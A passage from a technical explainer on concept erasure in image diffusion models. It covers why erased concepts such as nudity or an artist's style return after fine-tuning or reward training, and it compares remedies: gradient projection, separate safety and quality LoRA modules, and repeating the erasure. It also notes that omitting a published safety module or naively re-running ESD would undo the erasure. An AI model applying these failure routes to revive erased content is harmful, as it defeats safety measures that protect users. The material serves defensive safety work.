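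Projection would mainly counter changes through shared weights. It could also block the pull from a wrongly chosen reference model if the program includes the KL penalty in $g_R$. It would do less against amplification on prompts that don't name the concept, because an erasure loss such as ESD's covers only prompts that do. There are also several ways for projection to fail:

- When the erasure has fully converged, the direction of $g_E$ is mostly noise, so the first steps can do damage through curvature before the projection has a clear direction to remove.
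- A batch gives one average gradient, but different prompts may need protection in different directions, and some of these can cancel out in the average.
- Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's update. If the optimiser doubles the first number in $(1,-1)$, the step becomes $(2,-1)$, which raises the erasure loss again.

The program also has to compute a second gradient at every step. Alam and colleagues cite a related paper by Aladawi, Alam and Karray, *Projected gradient unlearning for text-to-image diffusion models*. Its subtitle describes the method as a defence against "concept revival attacks".

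### Keeping safety and quality in separate modules

*Safety Alignment Backfires* found that a LoRA trained on an erased model can learn to cancel the erasure. Its remedy, Modular LoRA, prevents the two from interacting during training. The developer stores the erasure as one LoRA, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$, detaches it, and trains a second LoRA, $\Delta W_{\text{new}}$, on the original model. The finished model uses both:

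$$W=W_0+\Delta W_{\text{safe}}+\Delta W_{\text{new}}$$

The researchers tested this with supervised fine-tuning on the three cartoon sets. The table gives averages over the sets. The Van Gogh score is CLIP similarity, and lower is better for every score in the table.

| Erasure and measure | Before | New LoRA trained with the erasure attached | New LoRA trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, exposed body parts | 4.5% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
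| SDD, exposed body parts | 3.7% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
| ESD, inappropriate images | 41.4% | 66.6% | 48.7% |
| ESD, Van Gogh's style | 0.171 | 0.199 | 0.165 |

Training the modules separately prevented most of the erased content from returning. It worked less well on the Danbooru drawings, where exposed body parts rose from 4.5% to 8.5% after ESD. In a test of teaching the model new subjects, the separate modules performed about as well as fine-tuning all the weights. *Safety Alignment Backfires* calls the method an intermediate solution.

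UCE's formula shows when the two modules should combine well. If the safety module maps the erased concept's embedding $c$ to the stand-in's output $v^*$, the finished layer gives

$$v^*+\Delta W_{\text{new}}\,c$$

The erasure holds in that layer as long as the new module adds little in the direction of the old output. Training the new module without the safety module present keeps it from learning to cancel the safety module, but it can still strengthen the concept for other reasons.

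Reward training could provide such a reason, because the generator draws the concept at its original rate while the safety module is detached, and it trains on those pictures. As in the earlier example of prompts that name the concept, amplification could raise the concept's share from 20% to 97%. The new module would then push strongly towards the concept, and the safety module, which the developer made for the original model, might not be enough to suppress it. Group normalisation could magnify a smaller difference in reward in the same way. The cartoon tests couldn't expose this problem because their training pictures contained no nudity. A developer who combines Modular LoRA with reward training should therefore filter the prompts and penalise the concept in the reward.

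The choice of reference model matters less here, since the quality module is supposed to start from the original model. But training the quality and safety modules separately works only for someone who has the safety module as a separate file. Publishing that file would let any user leave it out. Merging it into the weights before publication prevents this, but people who later fine-tune the merged model can no longer train the two modules separately.

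### Erasing again

The simplest remedy is to train for quality and then repeat the erasure. This works however the concept returned, as long as the second erasure covers the prompts that bring it back. With UCE, repeating the erasure is quick and safe. UCE computes the stand-in's output from the quality-trained matrix, so if the erased name already gives that output, the second edit doesn't change it.

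Repeating ESD requires more care. Let $B$ be the difference that the concept's name makes to the original model's noise prediction. After an ideal ESD erasure at the default strength of 1, the name contributes $-B$. Now suppose quality training leaves that response intact, and the developer runs ESD again with the current model as the frozen copy. ESD reverses whatever the name contributes, so the new target is

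$$-(-B)=B$$

The second erasure would restore the concept. If quality training moves the response back along a straight line from $-B$ to $B$, the second pass pushes away from the concept only once the response is more than halfway back. To avoid this, a developer can take the direction from the original model $O$ and everything else from the quality-trained model $Q$:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\leftarrow\epsilon_Q(x_t,t)-s\,[\epsilon_O(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_O(x_t,t)]$$

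SDD, which trains the response to the concept's name to match the response to an empty prompt, doesn't have this problem.

A second erasure can also undo some of the improvement in quality. If the developer responds with more quality training, the concept may return again, so the last step before release should always be an erasure followed by tests of both the concept and image quality. Those tests should use prompts that were not used in the erasure and, if the reward included a detector, a different detector. They should also use enough images to detect a concept that rarely appears. To show with 95% confidence that it appears in fewer than one image in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 images, with none containing it.

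Erasing a concept again protects a model only until someone trains it further. A company that fine-tunes models for customers through an online service can repeat the erasure and the tests on every customised version. Once a company has published the weights, it can't do this for the versions users train themselves, so it has to protect the model beforehand with a method such as Meta-Unlearning or ResAlign.
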